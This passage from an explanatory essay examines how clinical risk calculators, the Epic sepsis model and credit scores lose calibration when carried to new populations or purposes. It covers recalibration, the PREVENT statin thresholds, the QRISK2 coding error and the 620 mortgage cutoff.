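| Share of positives who have the disease | 47% | 7.5% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value, the number a patient with a positive result wants to know. For a base rate p, it equals (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)). A leaflet that lists 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is accurate in both the specialist clinic and general practice, but a doctor who learned in the clinic that a positive result means roughly even odds will be badly wrong in general practice.

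A calculator has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the base rate is built into the formula. Many calculators add up points for each risk factor, add a constant that reflects how common the event was in the original cohort, and convert the total into a probability. The conversion uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A patient with a calculated risk of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If that patient lives where the baseline odds are half those of the original cohort, the correct odds are 0.125, and the risk is 0.125/1.125, or about 11%.

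| Risk shown by the calculator | Correct risk if baseline odds are half as high |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 25% |

If doctors offer a drug at 10% risk, the error doesn't matter for a patient shown 40%, who should get the drug either way. But everyone shown a risk between 10% and about 18% will be offered a drug that their real risk doesn't call for. Changing the constant would correct the error without changing how patients rank by risk. Statisticians call this recalibration, and it requires counting events in the new population.

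### From Framingham to PREVENT

The Framingham score, developed from a long-running heart study in a Massachusetts town, is the classic example of a risk calculator applied to a new population. In 2003 researchers compared it with the records of 30,121 Chinese adults. According to *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea*, 8.0% of Framingham men and 2.8% of Framingham women had a coronary event within ten years, against 1.5% of the Chinese men and 0.6% of the Chinese women. If the whole gap were due to different baseline odds, a Framingham prediction of 20% would correspond to an actual risk of about 4% for a Chinese man. The right correction is smaller, because some of the gap came from differences in cholesterol and smoking, which the formula already allows for. When the researchers replaced the Framingham averages with Chinese ones, the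 predictions improved substantially.

American cardiologists also objected to the Framingham score. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* explains that it was derived only from White populations and covered only coronary disease. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced it with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke, with separate formulas for men and women and for Black and White patients. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports that the equations were derived from community studies with more than 24,000 participants and had c-statistics of 0.71 to 0.82 in those studies.

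The first validation, a year later, found good agreement for people with a predicted risk below 7.5% and overestimates above it. The guideline recommended a statin from 7.5%, so the overestimates affected the people it recommended treating. The errors were larger in two German cohorts, for which *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* reports overestimates of 43% and 63% for men. Recalibration to local event rates changed these to an underestimate of 3% and an overestimate of 11%.

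PREVENT, the replacement for the Pooled Cohort Equations, came out in 2023. Its developers used data on 3.2 million adults from 1992 to 2022, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. They dropped race as an input, added kidney function, and offered both ten-year and 30-year estimates. In a sample representative of the United States, *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT ranked people by risk more accurately than the older equations and was better calibrated. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two on 298,276 patients and found little difference in ranking, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were close to the observed rates.

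This improvement doesn't carry over everywhere. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested the older equations and PREVENT on 79,497 people in China. Among the men, the c-statistics were almost identical, at 0.675 for the older equations and 0.685 for PREVENT. But the men had only about 65% as many events as the older equations predicted, whereas PREVENT underestimated their risk by 29%. A hospital that compared only the c-statistics would not have seen that the two erred in opposite directions.

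There is also a serious argument that the older equations estimated the more useful quantity. Doctors use these calculators to decide whether to start a statin, so they want to know the patient's risk without one. But many people in modern cohorts take statins, which prevent some of the events researchers count. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* separated statin users from non-users in a large American cohort. Among non-users, the Pooled Cohort Equations came close to the observed risk except in the highest tenth, and PREVENT underestimated it. On this view, the older equations' well-known overprediction comes partly from failing to account for how many patients would be treated.

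That probably explains part of the gap. People who never start a statin differ in other ways from people who do, which confounds the comparison. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* also notes that wider use of statins, more operations to open arteries and better detection of events could not completely account for the overestimates in earlier studies. Still, the term "ten-year risk" leaves out an important assumption about what treatment the patient will get during those ten years.

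### A new score needs a new threshold

A treatment threshold applies only to the risk score it was set for. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) reports that PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations, so a patient at the old statin threshold of 7.5% would score roughly 4% on PREVENT. A doctor who switched to PREVENT but kept the 7.5% threshold would stop recommending statins to many people whose health had not changed.

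The 2026 American cholesterol guideline avoids applying old treatment thresholds to a new risk calculator by changing both together. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* says doctors should recommend a statin at a ten-year PREVENT risk of 5% or more, and may reasonably offer one from 3%. They may also offer one to people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3% but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. There were two reasons for going as low as 3%. That threshold on PREVENT selects about as many adults as 5% did on the older equations, and trials had found that the benefits of statins outweigh the harms at that level of risk. The trial evidence is the better reason, because a threshold chosen only to keep the number of patients constant would preserve any flaws in the old one.

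Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, measured the two changes separately in a national health survey of 24,199 people. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million adults from the group who take a statin or for whom the guideline firmly recommends offering one. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million of them, for a net loss of 3.0 million. But the weaker "reasonable to offer" criteria would add 20.8 million adults compared with the equivalent criteria in the old guideline, mostly because of the 30-year rule. Nearly 80% of adults in their fifties would meet at least one criterion. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) summarises another estimate of nearly 25 million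 newly eligible adults, also driven by 30-year risk.

Removing race from the formula had a drawback for Black adults that the overall average doesn't show. Under the firm recommendation, the share of Black adults who take a statin or should be offered one falls by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for adults overall. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the older equations' higher baseline for Black patients. They point out that Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates and are already less likely to receive guideline-recommended statins.

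### A coding error in QRISK2

English GPs use a different calculator, QRISK2, which gave some of them wrong results for seven years because of a software fault rather than a change in population. The software company TPP had built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its patient record system. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP left out some clinical codes and mistranslated others between two versions of the coding scheme that GPs use for diagnoses, so the calculator could miss a condition in a patient's record. The fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

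David Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that the error arose only when the software filled in the form from the patient's record. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version. Comparing the two versions is a good test for separating a coding error from a dropped assumption, because a coding error makes their results differ. This test would not have exposed the Framingham score's problem in China, where every correct copy of the formula gives the same misleading number.

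TPP also used a different remedy, correcting the code and recalculating the scores. By June 2016 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), had announced that the problem was fixed and that the overall risk to patients was low. Most scores had changed only slightly. GPs gave priority to patients whose new score fell on the other side of a treatment threshold, which for statins was 10% (20% until 2014).

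Some patients who had started a statin because of a score above 10% had a score below 10% once the code was corrected. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell what their score would have been without treatment. The letter advised GPs to admit this to these patients and offer them a choice between staying on the statin and trying a period without it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

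Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and kills quickly if doctors miss it. Epic Systems, whose records software covers about half of American patients, released a model in 2018 that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

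*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis, defined by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnostic codes combined with physical signs, occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, based on its highest score before sepsis began.

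The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that level the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total), catching 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missing 1,709. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

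The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it was less useful to a hospital trying to find the cases its clinicians were missing.

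Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's view that the researchers had skipped the tuning each hospital should do and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly. Epic also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The complaint about the threshold is partly fair, because a higher one would have produced fewer alerts. But it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at the study's threshold, and it would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

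Epic also denied that the model was secret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said administrators could see the full formula and customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. If so, the assumptions reached the hospital but probably not the nurse who saw the alert, so this is at least partly a case of assumptions not being passed on.

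Later work made the problem with timing clearer. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients at one hospital, in which researchers cut off the model's scores at different points in each patient's stay. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Chance alone would give 50%. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A buyer who wants an early warning needs the 53% figure.

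The model's performance varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of AUCs in external validations as 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where a warning would be most valuable. However, Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* presents a randomised trial at the MetroHealth system in Cleveland as evidence that sepsis warnings improve care. The trial measured how soon emergency patients received antibiotics. Its result is compatible with a mediocre AUC, because an alert can speed up treatment even if it is often wrong, provided that someone has time to respond.

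Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals can also now train the model on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all done this local training. For each system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

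| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and not at Emory, so one hospital can't use another's threshold. MetroHealth had the best discrimination but more false alarms per true case than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With a 12-hour horizon, staff at the four systems would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for every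 true case.

The study's definition of sepsis still depends partly on clinicians, since it counts only patients who had a culture and received antibiotics. Untreated cases are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the original.

### Whether a model can be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. Yet a hospital that asks whether a model has been validated usually wants a yes-or-no answer.

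Two examples suggest that the differences are large even among similar hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model for deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, predicted too many deaths on average. For a new group, the estimated range was 0.23 to 1.89 actual deaths for each one predicted. If the model predicts a 20% death rate at a hospital, the actual rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 38%.

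Measurement causes less obvious problems. A model that detected hip fractures from X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, sex, other personal details and hospital factors such as scanner model, the c-statistic fell to 0.52. The software had apparently learned which patients got which scanner. More careful measurement can also make predictions worse if the developers fitted the formula to careless measurements.

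Using a model can also undermine it. If doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, fewer of those patients have the event, and the model appears to overestimate risk. This resembles Daníelsson's objection to VaR, except that here the forecast goes wrong because people acted on it sensibly.

Taken literally, the argument that no model is ever validated would apply to any finding about the world, since nobody can test next year's patients. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of varied and recent settings would be reassuring. In practice, they object to relying on a single favourable study, which journals often require and which researchers can select from several attempts. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that readers can mistake "validated" for approval, even though many models that have been through a validation perform poorly. Like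 the green square on the dashboard, the word then shows that a test took place but not where, when or with what result.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then keep monitoring and updating it. This advice is sound but hard for small hospitals to follow. They cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients who had the outcome the model predicts. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of about 2%, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients, and a rural hospital could take years to see that many.

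### Calculators against doctors

Despite all these faults, seventy years of research suggests that doctors should not ignore calculators in favour of their own judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas nearly always did as well or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining data about a person. The clinical method uses informal thought and discussion, and the mechanical method uses a fixed rule.

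*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and close to tied in most of the rest. A formula, unlike a tired doctor, always gives the same answer to the same facts.

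Meehl described the best reason to overrule a formula, which is knowing a decisive fact that it leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and a doctor who overrules a calculator whenever a patient seems unusual will probably do worse than one who never overrules it.

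This evidence is strong, but it concerns how to combine information. It does not show whether a formula will stay accurate in a new population, whether its developers chose the right outcome, where to set the threshold, or whether patients do better when doctors see the score. The Epic model was a statistical formula, yet before anyone had ordered a blood culture, its scores barely distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Some formulas also depend on the judgement they are supposed to replace. The Wells score for blood clots in the lung includes an item for whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors assessing the same patient agree only moderately on it.

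Meehl's finding therefore supports keeping the calculator and correcting it, since a doctor's unaided estimate isn't guaranteed to be calibrated either. Using the calculator uncorrected can be worse than not using it. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested a Framingham formula for high blood pressure on 17,852 Norwegians. The formula ranked people by risk about as well as newly built models did, but it overestimated their risk. The paper also reports the formula's net benefit, a score that gives credit for treating people who would have developed the condition and subtracts a penalty for treating those who would not. Treating nobody scores zero. At higher risk thresholds the formula scored below zero, so doctors who followed it there would have done more harm than good. After a simple recalibration, which didn't change the ranking, it did almost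 as well as the best of the new models.

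## Credit scores and new purposes

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay what they borrow. Only the population changed when doctors took the Framingham score from Massachusetts to China, but credit scores have also changed purpose. Lenders first used them to decide who got a small loan, and later to approve mortgages, set interest rates and describe bonds to investors. Insurers now use the same credit records to price car insurance, and some employers read them before hiring. Each new use relied on assumptions that the earlier ones didn't need.

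### From points to odds

To build a scorecard, analysts sort a lender's past loans into those that borrowers repaid and those they didn't, and look for facts that separate the two groups. Suppose 60% of the borrowers who repaid owned their homes, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. Learning that an applicant owns a home then doubles the odds of repayment (the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults). Scorecards are commonly designed so that 20 points double the odds, and on such a card owning a home is worth 20 points. The analysts work out points for other facts in a similar way, allowing for overlap between them (homeowners also tend to stay longer in their jobs), and a clerk adds up the applicant's points.

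The total ranks applicants, but it doesn't give their odds of repaying. The lender needs a second table for that, based on how many borrowers at each score repaid, and the table holds only for one lender, one product and one period. Suppose a score of 620 meant odds of 15 to 1 among people who borrowed in a good year, so that 1 in 16 defaulted. Then unemployment rises, and the same score means odds of 8 to 1 among the next year's borrowers, so that 1 in 9 defaults.

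| Score | Odds, first cohort | Default rate | Odds, second cohort | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 3.75 to 1 | 21% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 600 | 7.5 to 1 | 12% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 620 | 15 to 1 | 6% | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 640 | 30 to 1 | 3% | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 660 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 32 to 1 | 3% |

Twenty extra points still double the odds of repayment in both cohorts, so the ranking is unchanged, but the scores are no longer calibrated, as happened with EuroSCORE. If the lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $12,000 on each default, it needs odds of 12 to 1 to break even. A threshold of 620 is safe in the first cohort. In the second, the lender loses an average of about $440 on each loan at 620 and doesn't break even until about 632. The change is not material for an applicant at 660, since the loan is profitable in both cohorts.

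### From the shop counter to the bond market

In *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009), the sociologist Martha Poon traces how a tool for small loans became part of mortgage finance. In the late 1950s, the firm Fair Isaac began selling custom scorecards to finance companies. Staff added up an applicant's points on a printed card, and a manager chose the threshold for approval. The main assumption was that new applicants would resemble the lender's past borrowers. The lender could check this against its own repayment records, but it never learned whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

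For its next product, Fair Isaac arranged for the three large American credit bureaus to calculate a general score from their files. The bureaus used three different formulas under one brand name, FICO. None of the formulas included income or occupation, because the bureaus couldn't keep such data reliable at a reasonable cost. A lender who bought the score had to assume that a person's record with other lenders would predict repayment of the new loan, and that the three versions were interchangeable. Rather than trust the first assumption, many card companies refined the score with data on their own customers, in effect making their own odds table.

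The score also covered only two years, while mortgages often run for 30. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) explains that the score ranks people by their chance of a bad credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, within that time.

Credit scores entered mortgage lending through Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which Congress chartered to buy home loans from lenders and turn many of them into securities. In the early 1990s Fair Isaac wanted to build a separate mortgage score from merged credit reports. Mortgage brokers assembled these reports and could "cleanse" them before anyone else saw them, and Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae would not buy loans scored on data that brokers could edit. In July 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to use the ordinary bureau score instead. Freddie Mac had enough mortgage records to test which items in a credit file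 best predicted mortgage default, but according to Poon it adopted the bureau score without running that test and never told even Fair Isaac why.

Freddie Mac tested whether the score ranked mortgage borrowers and found that those below 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660. Its researchers had also examined the two-year limit. A 1993 study by them, which Keys and colleagues cite, found that the score's predictive power fell by about 25% over three to five years. So people at Freddie Mac knew about this assumption, and the company set it aside. That was defensible, because the score still ranked borrowers and Freddie Mac's software also weighed the property, the size of the loan and the borrower's income.

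Credit scores reached the bond market last. Standard & Poor's, which rates bonds, had judged pools of mortgages by pool-wide features such as the average interest rate and regional spread. After working with Freddie Mac on its software, it built a rating system that assessed each loan separately and used the FICO score. It also offered to validate other firms' underwriting software, which put pressure on them to include the same score. In 1998, 30% of the non-prime mortgages in its data had a credit score, and by 2003 nearly all did. Bhide (2017) adds that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on bureau scores, and argues that this helps explain why securitisation, the packaging of loans into bonds, grew so much larger in the United States than in Europe.

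Poon describes the result as a shift from screening borrowers to managing risk. A lender who only screens needs a good ranking and a cautious threshold. A lender who offers loans to almost everyone, and charges more interest as the score falls, needs the estimated odds of default to be accurate at every score. An investor who buys the loans needs those estimates to stay accurate for years.

Standard & Poor's tested part of this by asking software makers for 10,000 to 15,000 random loans from three years of lending, plus 1,000 bad ones, and comparing predicted risk with what had happened. It repeated the test every six months. But a sample of past loans couldn't show how new kinds of mortgage would perform if house prices fell nationally. A Fair Isaac chart that Poon reproduced in the magazine *Limn* shows that the share of borrowers who went bad at a given score rose between 2005 and 2007.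 The scores still ranked borrowers by risk, but the odds in the table were out of date.

### How 620 became a label

Freddie Mac's 1995 letter told lenders to review applicants with lower credit scores more closely. *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, by Bubb and Kaufman, describes the letter's three levels of review. Above 660, a basic review of the credit history was enough. Between 620 and 660, the lender had to examine the whole history. Below 620, the lender had to be cautious, carry out a particularly detailed review and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances. Neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae made 620 a minimum. Fannie Mae wrote in 1997 that an underwriter could approve applicants with lower scores if other facts compensated for them.

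Traders and lenders soon used the numbers without these instructions. A borrower at 660 or above was "prime" and one below was "subprime", and many subprime lenders treated 620 as a further dividing line. The labels made small differences look large. If 20 points double the odds of repaying, a borrower at 621 has odds only 7% better than one at 619. The instructions had reached the lenders, but an investor who saw a column of scores could not tell which borrowers a loan officer had interviewed and which only the software had assessed.

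In a study published in 2010, Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold on for securitisation. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, where people should be nearly identical. They fitted a smooth curve to the data on each side of a credit score of 620 and measured the gap between the curves at that score.

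Among loans with little or no proof of income, there were about twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted within two years 10% to 25% more often than those just below, though they should have been very slightly safer. The average default rate was about 5%. Interest rates and down payments showed no similar jump. Keys and colleagues concluded that investors were more willing to buy loans above 620, so lenders who expected to sell them made less effort to check things the score leaves out, such as the borrower's job security. Loans with full paperwork had a similar jump in numbers at 600 but no clear jump in defaults. This fits the explanation, because the paperwork left less for a careless lender to miss.

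Bubb and Kaufman accept that defaults jump at 620 but offer a different reason. Lenders were following the letter, which told them to check less above the line, and the underwriting software had the same thresholds built in. Such a rule can make sense even if a lender keeps every loan. Suppose a detailed check costs $650 and catches half of the borrowers who would default, each of whom would cost the lender $20,000. The check saves $10,000 times the chance of default, so it is worth doing when that chance is above 6.5%. In the first cohort above, that means checking everyone below about 619. Defaults then jump at the threshold because nobody has weeded out the bad risks just above it. (In the second cohort the line should be at about 637, but lenders kept using 620.)

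To compare the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept. If easier sale caused the lax checks, the share of loans sold should also jump at the threshold. For loans made between 2003 and 2007, they found:

| Loans | Threshold | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's size limits | 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
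| Within the size limits | 660 | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Above the size limits | 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Above the size limits | 660 | +3.2 points | no significant change |

The jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private firms had almost stopped securitising mortgages. That is hard to explain if those firms' preferences had created the jump.

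Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* with data that also covered loans held by banks. For subprime loans with little paperwork, where they had first claimed an effect, they reported one in both the share sold and how quickly lenders sold them. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out these loans. They argued that asking for less paperwork is itself a form of lax checking and becomes more common at a credit score of 620, so borrowers on either side of that score are no longer comparable. They also found that differences in the time to sale were under a month.

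The two sides also disagree about laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues treat the laws as a temporary obstacle to selling loans, and found that the jump in loan numbers shrank while the laws were in force. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws also restricted risky loans directly, and found no fall in the share of loans sold.

Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of why lenders used 620. But their finding doesn't rule out that securitisation made lenders careless in general, because a lender could be careless at every score without causing a jump in defaults at 620. Under either explanation, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more than those just below it because lenders had examined them less, and investors could not see that from the score alone.

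### Consumer scores and bond ratings

By the mid-2000s a mortgage bond depended on two kinds of rating. Credit bureaus scored the borrowers by formula, while Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated the bonds using expert judgement aided by models. *The role of ratings in the subprime mortgage crisis* (Rona-Tas and Hiss, 2010) compares the two and identifies five problems behind the failures: reactivity, endogeneity, learning, correlated outcomes and conflict of interest.

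Reactivity is the problem Goodhart's law describes. For example, some borrowers paid to be added to a stranger's well-kept credit card account to raise their own scores. Endogeneity means that the rating affects the outcome it predicts, as when a low score leads to a higher interest rate that makes default more likely. Learning depends on feedback, which a card company gets from thousands of loans that succeed or fail within two years. A firm rating a new type of bond may see no failures until a crisis.

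Correlation between outcomes is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect an individual's score. Suppose borrowers have a 3% default rate in three years out of four and 15% in the fourth. A score that predicts a 6% risk is right on average. If 1,000 such loans defaulted independently, an investor could expect between about 45 and 75 defaults, but in the bad year there would be about 150. A lender with decades of business can absorb that, but a bond investor may hold loans from only one year. Models of mortgage securities therefore needed a separate assumption about how defaults move together.

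Conflict of interest was worse for the bond ratings because the banks selling the bonds paid for the ratings. Neither formulas nor experts seem to have solved the other problems. The bureau score was consistent but left out the house and the loan, and the experts who were supposed to consider them had little experience with the new products.

### Insurance and hiring

Credit scores predict missed loan payments, but car insurers want to predict claims. They generally use a separate formula, which analysts fit to the same credit bureau records with insurance losses as the outcome. The Federal Trade Commission tested this new use and told Congress in 2007 that the insurance scores do predict claims, and that little of their effect came from acting as a stand-in for race, though it could not establish why they work.

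State legislators and regulators cared a great deal about why credit scores predict insurance losses. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied their debates in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers argued that it is fair to use any fact that predicts losses. Policymakers tended to see the score as evidence of how responsible a person was, and they objected when a bad score might reflect a divorce or an illness instead. Many states now require insurers to make exceptions for such events. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let insurers use credit records to price car insurance.

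The policymakers would still object if the score were perfectly calibrated. If people who have been ill do file more claims, an exception for illness may make the prediction less accurate, but accuracy was only one of the things the policymakers wanted from a price.

Hiring is a weaker example of a lost assumption. Employers receive a credit report without a score, and usually have no formula connecting it to job performance. In *The Art of Deciding with Data* (2019), Kiviat interviewed people who make hiring decisions and found that they filled this gap with stories about how an applicant had got into debt. They could excuse some debts and not others, depending on what they imagined had happened. The makers of credit reports never claimed that the reports measured character, so no assumption was lost before they reached these employers, who added that assumption themselves.

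The evidence for using credit reports to screen job applicants is thin. A TransUnion official told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical link between credit reports and job performance or fraud. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) found some relation between credit scores and supervisors' ratings of employees, but none between credit scores and misconduct, which many employers hope to avoid. Federal law requires employers to get written permission for a credit check and to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. At least ten states restrict these checks further. Discrimination law may also apply if the checks exclude one racial group much more than another. Regulators often judge this by whether a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

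### The case for a general score

The mortgage rules that the bureau score replaced had serious faults. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that they had become so rigid that a lender who followed them exactly would never make a loan. Lenders also applied them inconsistently, and one firm's A-minus loan could look much like another's B. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's software, which used the score, with human underwriters. The software predicted default more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served badly. Some of the researchers worked for Freddie Mac, but the result is consistent with a long record of formulas outperforming unaided judgement.

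Scores therefore plausibly widened access to loans like these. The subprime boom as a whole is harder to count as a benefit, because some borrowers could have gotten prime loans and many others lost their homes.

The ranking held up well even in the worst years. Among the ordinary-sized loans from 2003 to 2007 in Bubb and Kaufman's data, about 23% of borrowers near 620 fell at least two months behind within three years, compared with 15% near 660, so a lender would have been right to prefer the borrowers at 660. But the odds of avoiding such a delinquency were 3.3 to 1 near 620 and 5.5 to 1 near 660, when they would have differed fourfold if every 20 points doubled the odds. A lender who priced loans on that assumption would have misjudged both the level of risk and the difference between the two groups.

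So the defence is strongest for a lender that keeps its loans, checks them every month and updates its table. It is weaker for a buyer of a 30-year bond, who pays once and can't make such updates.

### American mortgage scores in late 2026

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are replacing the classic FICO score. In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans going through its software. Since September 2026 any lender that sells loans to either company has been able to use VantageScore 4.0, from a firm that the three bureaus own. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's software that month carried a VantageScore. Lenders are due to deliver the first loans with the newer FICO 10T in December 2027, and broad use is due to start in September 2028, though the regulator warns that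 these dates may change. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from 1 January 2027. Both track how a borrower's balances have changed over time, while the classic score relies on a snapshot.

VantageScore and FICO both range from 300 to 850, but the same score can mean different odds on each. An executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage told Once's magazine of borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, which saved them thousands of dollars in fees. If 20 points doubled the odds on both scales, the odds implied by those two scores would differ almost tenfold for the same person. For people with long credit histories, the VantageScore can be the lower one. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified their pricing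 for VantageScore 4.0 and classic FICO. Unified pricing is sound only if equal scores carry roughly equal risk. The switch to PREVENT raised the same issue for statin thresholds.

Two scores can each be well calibrated and still disagree about one borrower, because they use different information. Lenders who always pick the higher score will tend to overrate borrowers. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. The higher of the two will be too high three times out of four, and by 10 points on average. With a 10-point error, apparent odds of 15 to 1 are really about 11 to 1.

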